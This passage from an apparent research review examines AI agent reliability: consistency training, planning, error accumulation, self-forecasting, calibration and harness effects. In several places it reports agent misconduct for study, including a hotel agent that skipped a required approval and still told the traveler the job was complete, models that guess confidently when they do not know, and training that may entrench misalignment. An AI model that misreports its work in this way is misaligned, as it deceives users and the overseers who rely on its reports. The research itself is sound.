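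Average progress rose in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, and the variation in progress between runs, relative to that average, fell in seven of them, by up to half. But the agents still rarely completed a task in every run. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, pass^3, the chance that three runs of a task all succeed, rose from 0.3% to 3.6% for the smaller of two Qwen2.5 models and from 0.6% to 3.0% for the larger. Having the models imitate successful runs gave higher rates of 5.4% and 7.1%, respectively. All these figures are rough because each benchmark had only eight test tasks.

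On the other benchmark, however, the larger model's pass@1 fell from 29.7% to 25.0%, a difference of only three runs in 64. On one customer-service task, the agent became more consistent mainly by failing more often. Rewarding agreement can reinforce bad habits as well as good ones, and *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) warns that it may entrench undesirable behavior. Training that also rewards success looks more promising. For example, the agents that learned to manage their own context improved more on pass^4 than on pass@4.

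Making a model more consistent can also reduce variety. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), every model trained with reinforcement learning used fewer distinct approaches to math problems than its base model, even when the training method was supposed to preserve diversity. But reinforcement learning may not be the main cause. In one family of models studied in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), reinforcement learning restored about 5% of the diversity lost earlier. Using the same approach every time does little harm in customer service, but a programmer who picks the best of an agent's ten attempts needs those attempts to differ.

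### Which parts of reliability have moved

The strongest evidence for reasoning training shows that agents succeed more often on tasks with checkable answers and recover better from mistakes they can undo. Both improvements should make repeated runs more consistent, though few studies have measured pass^k before and after the training. The evidence on robustness is mixed, because reasoning that helps with a hard problem can also make an agent more easily influenced by irrelevant text. The open models that allow a direct comparison got worse at declining impossible requests with reasoning training. None of these studies shows that reasoning makes the remaining failures less harmful.

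It is also unclear whether reasoning improves consistency beyond the gain expected from a higher success rate. Researchers could test this by comparing a small model at high reasoning effort with a larger one at low effort, on tasks where their pass@1 is equal. If reasoning itself improves consistency, the small model should have the higher pass^20. Including requests with a missing detail and actions that can't be undone would test whether any advantage holds in the situations where companies most need it.

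## Whether better planning makes agents more reliable

Agents spend part of their reasoning on planning, and developers often prompt them to write a plan before they act. How much this helps depends on why agents fail at long tasks. The hotel agent could fail because its plan leaves out the manager's approval, which a better plan would prevent. It could also plan to get the approval but then enter the wrong booking number, an execution error that a better plan would not prevent.

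### Carrying out a plan that someone else has made

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested execution alone by giving models the plan and the knowledge they needed. The knowledge was a dictionary in the prompt that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The researchers supplied the plan by naming a word in each turn, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total.

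The researchers first tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model that was right 99% of the time at every step would have taken 69 turns to make a mistake in half of its runs.

Larger models kept going for many more turns than smaller ones, and the gains did not seem to shrink as size increased. The task required no outside knowledge, so their advantage did not come from knowing more. Majority voting among answers from a smaller model helped only marginally. These results support the view that more capable agents are more reliable, because larger models were more dependable at a task whose single steps most of the smaller models could already do.

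### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The models also became less accurate from turn to turn, either because the growing history confused them or because their own earlier errors did. To separate these possible causes, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured each model's accuracy at turn 100.

Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further with every increase in the share of planted errors. The researchers call this second effect **self-conditioning**. They attribute it to training, which they say teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of errors is another error.

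Greater model size removed only the effect of length on accuracy. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and another model with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but errors planted in the history still made them less accurate.

Reasoning removed the other effect, at least on this task. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. Their reasoning also didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which may have kept old errors from causing new ones. Agents doing real work often have to build on earlier results, so their mistakes may be more likely to affect later steps.

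Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in a single reply. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add up more than six numbers. The reasoning models reached the following lengths with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Steps in one reply | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
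| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column treats errors as independent and equally likely at every step. All four models would score above 99.8% on a test of single steps.

Prompting models to recheck the total at every turn had mixed results. The checks filled up the context window, and some models made arithmetic errors while checking. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked better. However, that method is less suited to most agents' work than to keeping a running total, where only the last total matters.

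Sinha and colleagues checked whether the effect occurs in practice by reading another team's notes on failed agent runs. They estimated that earlier errors led to later ones in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% on a simulation of household chores. These figures are rough because people can disagree about which step in a run was wrong.

### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

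Sinha and colleagues were partly responding to *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a widely debated paper from Apple. The paper tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle, gradually increasing the size. Beyond a certain size, accuracy dropped to almost zero. On the Towers of Hanoi, models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves.

The researchers then put a solution algorithm in the prompt for the models to follow, but the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The same thing happened with a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides. This suggests that finding the plan was not the main obstacle. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted the failures as a general weakness in following logical steps, while Sinha and colleagues interpreted them as execution errors building up over a long task.

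*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. One objection was that the list of moves for 15 disks is too long for the models to write out, and some models had written that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves instead, several models were almost always right, although there were few trials.

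The other objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also made this objection to the original experiments.

Shojaee and colleagues accepted this and removed the cases with six or more pairs. But most models had already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Output limits explain less of the result. By Lawsen's own estimate, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the solution with 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed before nine. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. The models made illegal moves, whereas a model that was only keeping its answer short would have left moves out.

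*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the view that execution was at fault. It supplied an explicit rule for each move, found the same collapse, and attributed it to an accumulation of small random errors. But a constant error rate can't fully explain the collapse. If the first mistake tends to come around move 40, a constant rate implies that roughly half of the attempts at the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, should also fail, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it nearly every time. Shojaee and colleagues also found that models reasoned less as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, even with plenty of tokens left, and this may have raised the error rate on larger puzzles.

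How the model carries out the plan makes a large difference. MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 disks by using a fresh call for each move and voting on the answers. Running code can also help. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models on problems that required long chains of exact steps. They solved 1% of the problems without tools and 88% when they could run code.

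### Which part fails in agents' work

Puzzles that give the agent a plan can't show how often agents plan badly in ordinary work. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes its backups too early in a job. Every command may run correctly, but the order is wrong, and the agent may be unable to undo the damage.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) sorted 6,967 mistakes that agents made in long tasks. Action and execution errors, such as using the wrong settings or repeating a command that had just failed, made up 45.1%, and planning and strategy errors, such as skipping a necessary step, made up 24.0%. But about 46% of planning errors were original faults rather than consequences of an earlier mistake, compared with 35% of execution errors. That leaves about 1,100 original execution errors and 770 original planning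 errors, so planning causes a larger share of the trouble than the raw totals suggest.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) attributes more of agents' failures to planning. In its tests, agents that chose one step at a time made short-sighted choices early and rarely recovered. Agents that looked several steps ahead before choosing stayed on a correct path for longer and recovered more often.

### Planning first or acting step by step

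Most agents work step by step. In the usual design, called ReAct, the model reasons briefly, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) compared this with writing the whole plan in advance. The 40 solvable tasks included stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds. A program checked whether the rules allowed each action.

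All four models did better when they planned first. GPT-4o had the best result, solving 77.5% of the tasks with a complete plan, compared with 40.0% when it worked step by step. The step-by-step agents could have written a full plan and then followed it, so the task didn't force them to do worse. Instead, they committed to one action at a time and checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. They also cost more, at about 3 cents per run compared with less than 1 cent for planning in advance.

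These conditions favored planning because nothing unexpected happened and an agent could not learn from an illegal action, which ended the run. The models were older ones that don't reason before answering. More elaborate planning did not help them either. A method that explores several partial plans used about 22 times as many tokens as a plain request for a plan, and it lowered success in three of the four models.

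*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used more recent models and tasks in which an agent can recover from a rejected call. It measured both final success and the share of runs without any invalid tool call, such as an attempt to delete a contact before looking up its identifier. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on two sets of 200 tasks. Each cell lists the success rate, then the share of runs without an invalid call.

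| Method | Function-calling tasks (BFCL) | Tasks with changing data (ToolSandbox) |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 61% / 69% | 59% / 74% |
| Writes a plan but need not follow it | 78% / 78% | 61% / 82% |
| Has to follow the plan | 94% / 47% | 69% / 48% |
| Has to follow a plan that a model has checked | 94% / 94% | 63% / 94% |

The agent had the highest or joint-highest success rates when it was made to follow an unchecked plan, but more than half of the runs contained an invalid call. The agent often succeeded by repairing its errors, which works only for mistakes it can undo. Checking the plan first removed most of the invalid calls.

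Checking plans did not bring the same benefit in airline and retail customer service. GPT-5.4 succeeded most often there (51%) when it followed an unchecked plan, but it had the most runs without an invalid call (95%) when it acted step by step. In a separate test, having GPT-5.4 check the plans barely changed the share of runs without an invalid call and added about 40,700 tokens and three minutes per task. The researchers suggest that customers' replies make plans out of date, which would also explain why planning ahead works better on puzzles.

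Some of the apparent benefit of planning may come from the extra attempts it involves. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compared agents that search through several candidate plans with agents that make three ordinary step-by-step attempts and let a model pick the best. Searching was better overall, but repeated attempts did slightly better on software repairs. With DeepSeek-V4, they succeeded on 41.0% of repairs, compared with 40.0% for searching.

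Agents don't always follow the plan in their instructions. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs of a coding agent whose standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. Removing the plan lowered the share of bugs the agent fixed, and a bad plan lowered it even more. Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps helped. Adding sensible extra steps early on sometimes did harm, apparently because they didn't fit how the model had learned to work.

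A developer can also put the plan into code. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Alibaba in which an expert writes the procedure as a program that calls the model only for particular subtasks. The system passed 35.56% of a set of travel-planning tasks, compared with 18.00% for the best earlier system using the same model. The fixed program should also make runs more alike, but the pass rate is an average and can't show whether the same tasks succeed every time.

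The comparisons by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues and by Rezaeian and colleagues have the same limit. Both teams ran each task once with each method, so their results show that planning can raise average success but provide no evidence about pass^k.

### Does it matter if the order changes?

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents choose similar actions from run to run but perform them in different orders. This is sometimes harmless, as when an agent reads two files before editing either. It matters when one step depends on another, as with the shop that allowed only one exchange call.

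Agents tend to be wrong more often when their steps vary between runs. Yagubyan (2026) found in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* that agents were right 90.2% of the time when they used much the same tools in the same order across runs, and 61.2% of the time when they did not. Differences in the details they passed to the tools had no clear effect. About 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps.

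Harder tasks could produce both more varied paths and more errors, so this doesn't prove that changing the order causes failures. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found a similar pattern in 8,000 runs, but the pattern reversed on the hardest questions. In 52 of 61 cases where a model took nearly the same path every time on a hard question, most of its answers were wrong.

### Fixed plans in repeated runs

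Two experiments varied how agents plan and ran each task several times. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) compared web agents that made one plan at the start with agents that made a new plan at every step, running them five times on each of 158 difficult tasks. The researchers concluded that a single plan makes agents more consistent.

Their figures are less clear. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and an ordinary list of steps, the agent with a single plan succeeded in 53% of its runs on the tasks it solved at least once, compared with 39% for the agent that kept replanning. But it solved only 9 tasks (5.7%) at least once, compared with 15 (9.5%), so its average success rate was slightly lower, at about 3.0% against 3.7%. It may look more consistent only because it never solved the harder tasks. Both groups of solved tasks are also very small.

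Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) offer a better test in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, running each task three times on a simulated desktop computer. They first removed the randomness in how three small open models choose words, then also had each model write one plan and reuse it in every run. The table gives pass^3 for each setup.

| Model | Normal settings | Randomness removed | Randomness removed, same plan every time |
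|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |

Compared with removing the randomness alone, the fixed plan helped one model, made little difference to another and hurt the third. A fixed plan can hurt because the agent repeats any flaws in it.

Plans based on experience did better. A model studied earlier runs of each task, noted what had worked and wrote a plan for the next runs, then repeated the process. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and its average success from 68.1% to 72.5%. Kimi K2.5's average rose only slightly, from 55.5% to 56.3%, but its pass^3 rose from 38.2% to 42.4%, so most of its gain was in consistency. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got worse after the first round and ended slightly below where it had started, with a pass^3 of 66.2% compared with 67.3%. The method also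 relied on knowing which earlier runs had succeeded, which a company would have to find out for itself.

Before testing any planning, the researchers rewrote the instructions to make clear what counted as success. This raised pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude, larger gains than those from the improved plans they added later. The rewriting drew on the grading scripts, so ordinary users could not match it exactly. But the gains suggest that some of the variation between runs comes from agents guessing differently about what the user wants, which a better plan can't fix if it starts from the wrong guess.

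## Whether agents can tell when they will fail

An agent's failure does less harm if somebody gets a warning. In all 15 runs in which the hotel agent skipped the manager's approval, it also told the traveler that the job was complete, so nobody had a reason to check. An agent that would fail one task in five is still quite usable if it flags those tasks for a person to handle.

### What a good forecast is worth

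Suppose two agents each attempt 1,000 tasks and succeed at 800. Agent C states 80% confidence on every task. Agent D states 95% confidence on 700 tasks and 45% on the other 300, and it succeeds at those rates, completing 665 of the 700 and 135 of the 300.

Both agents are perfectly calibrated, but C's figures are useless for deciding which tasks to check. With D, a company can skip checking 700 tasks, 95% of which succeed, and send the other 300 to its staff, who will find 165 of the 200 failures. Checking 300 of C's tasks at random would find about 60 failures.

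The Brier loss, or mean squared error, is lower for D (lower is better):

Agent C: 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

Agent D: 0.7 × (0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95²) + 0.3 × (0.45 × 0.55² + 0.55 × 0.45²) ≈ 0.11

Discrimination separates C and D more clearly. If ties count as half, C scores 0.5 because all its success–failure pairs are tied. Of D's 160,000 such pairs, 109,725 are in the right order and 45,550 are tied, so D scores about 0.83.

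If a correct result earns $10 and an uncaught error costs $90, C would lose $10,000 doing its 1,000 tasks unsupervised. D would earn $3,500 on the 700 tasks it was confident about, and people could do the rest.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. If D had stated 99% and 85% instead of 95% and 45%, the company could use past results to find the actual success rate for each figure. This correction would not help with C, because C gives every task the same figure.

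### Scoring that teaches guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) study hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They argue that the usual ways of training and testing models discourage them from expressing uncertainty. In one example, they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

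Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one it has barely seen. But it has learned what a birthday looks like, so it will tend to produce a plausible date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage.

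Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer, so developers who choose models by their test scores favor models that guess. Of ten popular benchmarks that the team examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs widely used to test agents, gave none, so an agent that hands a repair it can't make back to a person scores no better than one that submits broken code.

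Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for errors in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence the examiner wants. For a model with a chance p of being right:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 90%, the model loses nine points for an error, the same ratio as the $90 error and $10 success above, and should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

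A later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 factual questions. The team also tested a simple method for reducing errors: a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. By the published scores, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of the questions to 14%, but it also cut right answers from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would therefore rank the more careful version lower. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method raised all four models' scores at every penalty tested.

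Models declined to answer more often when they were told the penalty for errors, but not often enough. When the penalty was three or nine points, all four scored lower without the double-check than they would have by declining every question.

This experiment shows which behavior a scoring rule favors, but the team did not train a model under the new rule to see whether it would learn to decline. Kalai and colleagues also concede that ordinary users rarely state how serious an error would be for them.

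Some evaluators have changed how they score. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalize declining to answer. In Artificial Analysis' December 2026 results for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 had both the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it did not get right. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest share, giving wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they did not get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was next at 8%.

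The model that knows the most is therefore not necessarily the one that guesses the least. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* similarly rejects the idea that only large models can avoid hallucinations. But a low rate of wrong guesses doesn't prove good judgment, because a model can achieve it by declining to answer nearly every question.

### Asking before, during and after the work

Agents have a harder forecasting problem than models that answer a single question, because their success depends on steps they have not yet taken. A forecast made before a run can only sort tasks by how difficult they are for the agent. If the agent has a chance p of completing a task, even a forecaster who knew p exactly would have an average Brier loss of p(1 − p). Averaging this over tasks links it to outcome consistency:

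lowest possible Brier loss before a run = (1 − outcome consistency) / 4

The agents in the Princeton study had corrected consistency scores from 0.44 to 0.84. Even the best possible forecasts made before a run would have had a loss of 0.14 for the least consistent agent and 0.04 for the most consistent. Inconsistent agents are hard for anyone to predict, and forecasts can only improve on these losses by using information from the run itself.

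In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them.

The researchers then offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for a solved task and charging $1 for a failure. They chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them, and told it the result of every contract it accepted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made a profit. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behavior and roughly broke even. All the models kept predicting success more than half the time, even after repeated failures. Their decisions were reasonable given their forecasts, so inaccurate forecasts held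 them back. The models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, and got little better at picking the right ones.

In the last experiment, ten models worked on 499 software repairs from SWE-bench and gave a new forecast after every tool call. Only four of the ten were significantly better at separating successes from failures after submitting their work than they had been at the start, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the forecasts to improve as the models got to know each task. The Claude Sonnet models improved early on, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve. Their confidence then rose gradually on the tasks they would fail, and they became worse at telling the two apart than they had been at the start.

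Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder repairs and had a second copy of the same model forecast the chance that each would succeed. The second copy read the task, the unfinished work or the finished repair, and it could explore the code but not run it. In one version, the prompt told it to look for bugs before forecasting. Each cell in the last three columns gives the average forecast, then the discrimination.

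| Model | Actual success | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% / 0.62 | 73% / 0.58 | 61% / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% / 0.53 | 77% / 0.51 | 62% / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% / 0.64 | 61% / 0.55 | 47% / 0.64 |

All three models were slightly worse at telling which repairs would work after seeing the finished repair than before the work began, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure of the difference. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking repairs falsely reassured the models. One model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the task required knowing the exact name of a browser setting. After reading the repair, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the repair failed.

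Forecasts made partway through a task were no more useful. Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% when it was a quarter of the way through to 17% when it was three quarters through, but it fell slightly more on the tasks that Claude went on to solve.

Looking for bugs lowered the forecasts, which brought them closer to the real success rates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by about the same amount on good and bad repairs, so the search added no information about which repairs were good. Adjusting the model's ordinary forecasts to match known results worked far better, cutting the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and success rate among forecasts of similar confidence) to 0.01, compared with 0.30 after the bug search. For Gemini and Claude, the forecasts fell more on bad repairs, which would be a real improvement if it holds up in a larger test. The search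 also more than doubled the cost of each review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

### Do stronger models predict themselves better?

Barkan and colleagues found that more capable Claude models were less overconfident on the short programming tasks and better at ranking them, but the GPT and Llama models did not show this trend. On the software repairs, models that reason before acting were no better at forecasting than those that don't. Kaddour and colleagues saw no clear pattern among their three models. In the Princeton study, calibration improved much more steadily than discrimination.

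Better models can also look less overconfident just by succeeding more often, even if they still can't identify a single failure in advance. Greater capability therefore brings some improvement in calibration, but does not by itself improve discrimination, the ability to tell likely failures from likely successes.

The self-prediction experiments don't include the leading models of late 2026. Those models may do better, particularly if their developers trained them to predict their own failures, but greater capability alone did not reliably produce good forecasts in the models tested. Training that rewards only right answers may even make forecasts worse, since the reasoning models in AbstentionBench declined unanswerable questions less often than the models they came from.

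### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward used in reasoning training. Their model writes out its reasoning, an answer and a confidence c. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

reward = y − (c − y)²

The subtracted term is the Brier loss for that answer. An answer with a chance p of being right earns p² on average if the model honestly states p as its confidence. The best strategy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right, since a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0. Not every scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic penalty for confidence, a model that honestly states 30% confidence in an answer would lose 0.31 on average, so it would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, which would still earn 0.

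The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions about a set of paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. Compared with the ordinary reward, the new reward lowered calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised discrimination from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.69. Accuracy fell slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%.

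Some of the benefit carried over to six other sets of questions. Calibration error there was 0.21 with the new reward, compared with 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.40 before any training. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the ordinary reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method to confidence that the model states partway through its reasoning.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applied the same idea to agents. In simulated household chores, text adventure games and online shopping, a small Qwen model had to state with every action how confident it was that the whole task would succeed. On recorded runs, its discrimination between success and failure rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Steps in the top tenth by confidence were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to come from successful runs.

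Much of this could come from the agent lowering its confidence as the steps add up, which would improve its forecasts without self-knowledge because long runs are more likely to fail. Hathidara found that a predictor using only the step number and the length of the agent's output made better forecasts than the trained agent on chores and games. After he removed the influence of both, the trained agent's discrimination was between 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained agent's was close to chance.

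Hathidara also trained an agent while it carried out the chores, which cut its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering its success rate. From the first step, the agent could recognize many of the tasks it would fail, but it had much more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such training is therefore more useful for agents that keep failing the same tasks than for agents that fail mostly by chance, and chance failures make repeated runs unreliable.

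### Predicting failure from outside

A company can build a separate predictor from records of which tasks the agent completed, instead of asking the agent. The simplest predictors use only information about the task. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts which agents will solve which programming tasks by combining estimates of task difficulty and agent ability. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) also found that features of a task predict success, but some of those features describe the correct repair, which isn't known until the work is done.

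Other predictors use the agent's record of actions. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), from Salesforce, describes a simple statistical model that uses signals from the whole run, such as how the agent's certainty about its words changes from step to step. A general version of the model was not trained on GAIA, the set of web research questions, but had the lowest calibration error there of the methods compared.

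A predictor can also use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compared several predictors on three small open models, each doing three kinds of programming task. The probabilities that a model gave to its own words were poor at separating successful runs from failed ones, with discrimination between 0.45 and 0.70 across the nine combinations of model and task. The Salesforce method scored between 0.58 and 0.80, and the better of two activation methods scored between 0.70 and 0.84. The activation methods were the most accurate in all nine combinations, but most companies can't use them with commercial models.

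Activations may also be less useful for predicting success in models that reason at length. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tried to predict success from activations before a model had written anything. This became harder at high reasoning effort, possibly because the result then depends more on reasoning the model has not yet done.

### Asking the agent or watching it

Mammen and colleagues did not ask their agents for a forecast, so their results can't show whether watching an agent is better than asking it. The experiments by Damani and colleagues and by Hathidara allow that comparison. The table gives discrimination for three sources of forecasts. On the questions, the outside predictor is the better of two classifiers the researchers trained on the model's answers. On the agent tasks, it is the predictor that uses only step number and output length.

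| Test | Agent without confidence training | Agent with confidence training | Outside predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions like those in training | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Other sets of questions | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Household chores | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Text adventure games | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Online shopping | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Even crude outside predictors always predicted failures better than an agent without confidence training did. Confidence training closed most of the gap and sometimes put the agent ahead. It also carried over to unfamiliar questions better than outside predictors did, perhaps because the model can use the same internal information it used to find the answer.

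The evidence therefore supports training agents specifically for predictability, at least to improve discrimination. Greater capability improves calibration somewhat, and a company can correct the remaining error using its own records. Only the developers of the leading models can train them this way, and these results suggest that the training need not reduce accuracy much. But both experiments used small models, so a leading model might not gain as much.

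A company that buys access to a model usually can't retrain it, so an outside predictor is the better choice for now. The predictor needs enough past runs with known results, and someone has to update it when the vendor changes the model or customers start asking for different things.

Timing also limits how useful an outside predictor is. Step counts can't predict failure at the start of a run, and the predictors that Mammen and colleagues tested used the record of the whole run. A late warning is good enough for a software repair, which a person can still reject, but a warning about a refund has to come before the agent sends the money.

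## What changes outside the model do for reliability

A company that can't retrain its model can still change the software around it. People who hold the third view expect such changes to improve reliability more than waiting for a better model would. The fairest test of this changes only the software and keeps the model fixed, and researchers ran many such tests in 2026.

### One model, several harnesses

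Koc and colleagues ran 18 models in all five of their harnesses. A typical model scored 8.3 percentage points higher in its best harness than in its worst. In a typical harness, the best model scored 47.9 points higher than the worst. A rough calculation from their totals suggests that chance alone would produce a gap of two to three points between the best and worst of five equally good harnesses, so most of the 8.3-point gap is probably real.

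Averaged over the 18 models, the harnesses all scored between 42.2% and 44.7%. None was best in general, because a harness that suited one model often didn't suit another. The choice of harness matters more to a company considering only leading models. Among the five highest-scoring models, the typical gap was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses, although Koc and colleagues warn against drawing a general rule from models picked by their scores.

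Other comparisons differ on how much the harness matters. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), 12 models in the same harness differed by 16.8 points, while GPT-5.5 varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a programming test in which changing the harness moved scores by 27.4 points and changing the model moved them by 29.4. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran three open models on 642 software tasks in three harnesses, found the smallest effect. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in results, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. The harness had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

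Some of the reported differences may be noise. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons ran each combination of model and harness only once or twice. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved GPT-4o's success rate on τ-bench by 27 points, but that was four tasks out of 15, which could easily be chance.

Few of these experiments report whether an agent succeeds repeatedly at the same task. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) explains why an average success rate isn't enough. Like reasoning training, a better harness can make an agent succeed more often at tasks it could already do but stop it from solving some harder ones. One harness optimized for classifying text slightly raised pass@1 on two of the unfamiliar datasets but lowered pass@64 on all of them.

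An agent can also succeed at different tasks in two harnesses even when its average scores are similar. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran 570 cases three times in each of two harnesses. With a Qwen model, 75 cases succeeded in most runs only in the first harness, and 59 only in the second. These counts overstate the effect of changing the harness, because two batches of runs in the same harness would also differ on some cases. A company that knows which tasks its agent can be trusted with should still test it again after changing the harness, even if the average score stays the same.

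### Do stronger models benefit less?

If better models make the harness less important, the gap between good and bad harnesses should shrink as models improve. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates for a weaker and a stronger Claude model in three sets of results. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected the first set, which covers software repairs. *Meta-Harness* (2026) used an automatic search to improve a harness for command-line tasks, and the table compares the improved harness with Claude Code. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) tested long office tasks in several languages.

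| Tasks | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 33.6–53.6% | Claude Opus 4 and 4.5: 73.2–77.6% |
| Command-line tasks | Claude Haiku 4.5: 27.5–37.6% | Claude Opus 4.6: 58.0–76.4% |
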